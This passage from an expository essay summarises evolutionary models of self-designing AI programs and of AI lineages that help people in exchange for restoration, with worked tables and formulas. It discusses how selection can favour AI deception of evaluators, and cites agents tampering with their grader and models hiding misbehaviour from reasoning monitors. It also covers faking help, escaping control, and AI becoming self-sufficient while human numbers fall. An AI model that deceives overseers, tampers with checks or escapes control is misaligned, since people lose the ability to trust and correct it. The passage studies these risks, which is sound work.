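In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1. Half of its successors have a fitness of 1.5 and half have 0.5. The next step raises or lowers fitness by 0.25, the one after that by 0.125, and so on. A program whose lineage goes up and then down has a fitness of 1.25, which is average for its generation. But its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while the descendants of a program whose lineage went up twice can approach 2. These limits are the two programs' lineage exponents, and the lineage with the lower exponent dies out.

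Nothing so far guarantees that fitness rises. Suppose every program can design only one kind of successor, which is half as fit as itself. Fitness then falls from 1 to ½, ¼ and so on towards zero, because selection never has a fitter alternative to favour. Harris shows that this cannot continue if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is as fit as the original and produces only more copies of itself. The table shows what happens if one successor in ten is a locked copy and the other nine are half as fit.

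| Generation | Mean fitness without locking | Mean fitness with locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Mean fitness falls at first, because most successors are worse than their parents. But locked copies of the first program maintain their numbers while the other programs decline, and by the fifth generation the locked copies make up 93 per cent of the population.

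Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and locking always has some minimum probability, mean fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach. Without an upper limit, a new program may be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those successors are failures, a large share of the programs running then will be useless, and this can happen repeatedly. A weaker condition, that a fixed share of each program's successors are at least as fit as it is, guarantees a minimum long-run growth rate, but mean fitness can keep fluctuating.

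Lineages in the model cannot merge their code, communicate or adjust to what people do. Real developers already copy one another's ideas, so a lineage that has fallen behind might recover in ways the model excludes. High fitness also does not guarantee that people are safe, since one bad program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others were excellent.

### When deception adds to fitness

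People may give computing power to programs that only seem useful. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. He assumes that programs inherit the two parts independently, so a deceptive program is no worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. In this model, with locking and an upper limit on fitness, evolution raises both parts to their maximum.

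Suppose capability gives the best programs a fitness of 2, and skill at deception adds another 0.5. Among equally capable programs, the deceivers then grow 25 per cent faster per generation. If they start with one deceiver for every thousand honest programs, they outnumber the honest programs after 31 generations. This can happen even if nobody wants a deceptive program, and better evaluation would slow it only by reducing the extra 0.5. Honest programs would win if the computing power needed for deception lowered a program's fitness by more than deception raised it, but Harris's assumption of independence rules this out.

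He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain no advantage from fooling people, but he acknowledges that they could still cheat on the tests. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. They also cite research by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised models whose written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Both cases produced behaviour that selection among lineages over many generations could favour, although neither involved such selection.

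### Lo and Zhao: helping people as insurance

Harris's model treats people only as the source of fitness. Lo and Zhao also model how AI behaviour affects people and how people respond. An AI instance, meaning a fixed amount of computing power running a model, can either use everything it earns to make more instances or spend part of its earnings on a service to people. They call the second choice aligned, meaning only that the instance helps people, whatever its objective.

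All the instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault or power shortage can disable them together. People then restore some of them. A lineage that helps people grows more slowly in ordinary times, but it recovers better after a failure if people prefer to restore the instances that helped. As with Cohen's desert seeds, selection favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth, and therefore the highest long-run growth rate.

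Suppose a failure occurs in one cycle in 20. In an ordinary cycle, an instance that doesn't help leaves two instances, and one that helps leaves 1.8. After a failure, people restore every instance that helped and no others.

| Share that helps | Ordinary cycle | Failure | Average | Lineage of 1 after 19 ordinary cycles and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| One tenth | 1.98 | 0.1 | 1.89 | about 43,000 |
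| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | about 99,000 |
| All | 1.8 | 1 | 1.76 | about 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps has the highest average growth but disappears at the first failure. In the best lineage, half the instances help people, and they don't have to foresee the failure or care about anyone to do so.

In general, if people offer only restoration, the share that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

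or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure, and *c* is the cost of helping, as a share of what an instance earns. The accuracy of people's choices is *s*, so an instance that helped has a chance *s* of being restored and one that did not has a chance 1 − *s*. Finally, *a* is the lineage's own capacity to restore itself, compared with what people can do for it. In the example *p* is 0.05, *c* is 0.1, *s* is 1 and *a* is 0, which gives one half. If people choose correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the share falls to 38 per cent. If the lineage also has a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, the share falls to 14 per cent.

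Helping disappears altogether beyond two thresholds. Selection favours some help only if people's accuracy is above

[(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *a*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

and, for a given accuracy, only if the lineage's capacity to restore itself is below

(2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

In the example, a lineage that cannot restore itself will help only if people choose correctly more than 74 per cent of the time. If they choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, it will help only if its capacity is less than 32 per cent of theirs. Even if they always choose correctly, this limit rises only to 53 per cent.

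People can do more by also rewarding helpful instances in ordinary times, for instance with extra hardware. If the reward is a share *B* of what an instance earns in a cycle, selection favours helping in every case when

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

The factor 2*s* − 1 appears because some rewards go to instances that did not help. With 90 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent cost, the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, in which relatedness takes the place of 2*s* − 1.

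### How the advantage disappears

A lineage can cross the thresholds without anyone deciding to stop helping. It might invest in its own backups instead of helping people. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, if each unit of resources invested this way adds more than eight units of capacity to recover, selection switches completely from helping to self-repair. Population growth can have a similar effect. Suppose a lineage starts with 5 per cent of people's capacity to restore each instance. If the AI population grows tenfold while people's total effort stays the same, that figure rises to 50 per cent, and selection no longer favours helping.

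People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which AI systems have helped takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the result, those who skip it do better. Williams's restrained foxes face the same problem. If people who check receive some of the benefit privately, checking can spread, but only if enough people already do it.

The insurance also depends on instances of the same lineage behaving differently. If all copies of an AI model do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage cannot keep half of them helping, so selection favours either all helping or none. With perfect accuracy, the limit on self-repair then falls from 53 to 16 per cent of people's capacity. This is a serious weakness in the hopeful result, because copies of one AI model often do behave alike.

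Even when selection favours some help, it may be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that AI activity that doesn't help people slows human population growth, and does so more as AI becomes more abundant. They tried 400,000 combinations of parameter values for a world in which AI lineages could not restore themselves and people gave no ordinary rewards. Selection favoured enough help to meet their condition for human survival in 2.4 per cent of cases. With a 20 per cent reward, the figure was 36.4 per cent. They chose the parameter ranges as illustrations, so these percentages are not estimates of the chance that people will survive.

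The result closest to Butler's hope concerns AI that cannot recover without people. If such AI harms people, they become less able to restore it, and repeated failures shrink the AI population before it can eliminate people. This protects people even if the AI helps them too little for their population to grow. But once AI can recover and grow without people, the AI population can keep growing while the human population shrinks.

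Direct control, as in domestication, can favour helpful AI, but harsher control is not always better. Suppose helping costs 10 per cent of an instance's offspring, faking help costs 15 per cent, escaping control costs 20 per cent, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Selection favours genuine help if instances judged unhelpful lose between about 12 and 56 per cent of their offspring. Smaller penalties favour openly selfish instances, while larger ones favour fakes because people sometimes penalise genuinely helpful instances by mistake. When control ends, its effects can fade quickly. If helping costs 5 per cent and brings no advantage, the ratio of helpful to selfish instances falls to about 8 per cent of its former value within 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

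### Whether either model favours future freedom

Both models bear on whether selection favours future freedom, though neither measures it. In Harris's tree, a program's success depends on what its descendants can become, much as the eventual winners among Lenski's bacteria had better prospects than their rivals. But the number of possible futures doesn't matter in itself. A program with one excellent line of successors has the same lineage exponent as one with a thousand equally good lines, provided neither also produces worse successors. If half of a program's successors in every generation are useless, the extra variety halves its family's growth.

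Harris proves that with locking and an upper limit on fitness, locked copies take over. Eventually, nearly every running program can produce only copies of itself, which is close to the opposite of future freedom. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked ones, and the ability to produce them can remain valuable. Whether selection among self-designing programs preserves their capacity to change therefore depends on whether much better designs always remain to be found.

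When Lo and Zhao's lineages help people, they keep open a second way to recover from a failure. As with the seeds, selection favours a particular amount of insurance, not the widest range of behaviour. A lineage that restores itself also gains freedom from people, and selection favours this when it takes fewer resources than helping them. In that case, the AI lineage's added freedom can reduce everyone else's.

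People face a similar choice about whether to stay able to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao suppose that people who do so have fewer offspring in normal times but are the only ones who reproduce if AI systems fail. If independence reduces their offspring by 30 per cent and such failures occur in 6 per cent of human generations, selection favours a population in which a fifth of people stay independent. That share falls to 2 per cent if failures occur in only 0.6 per cent of generations.
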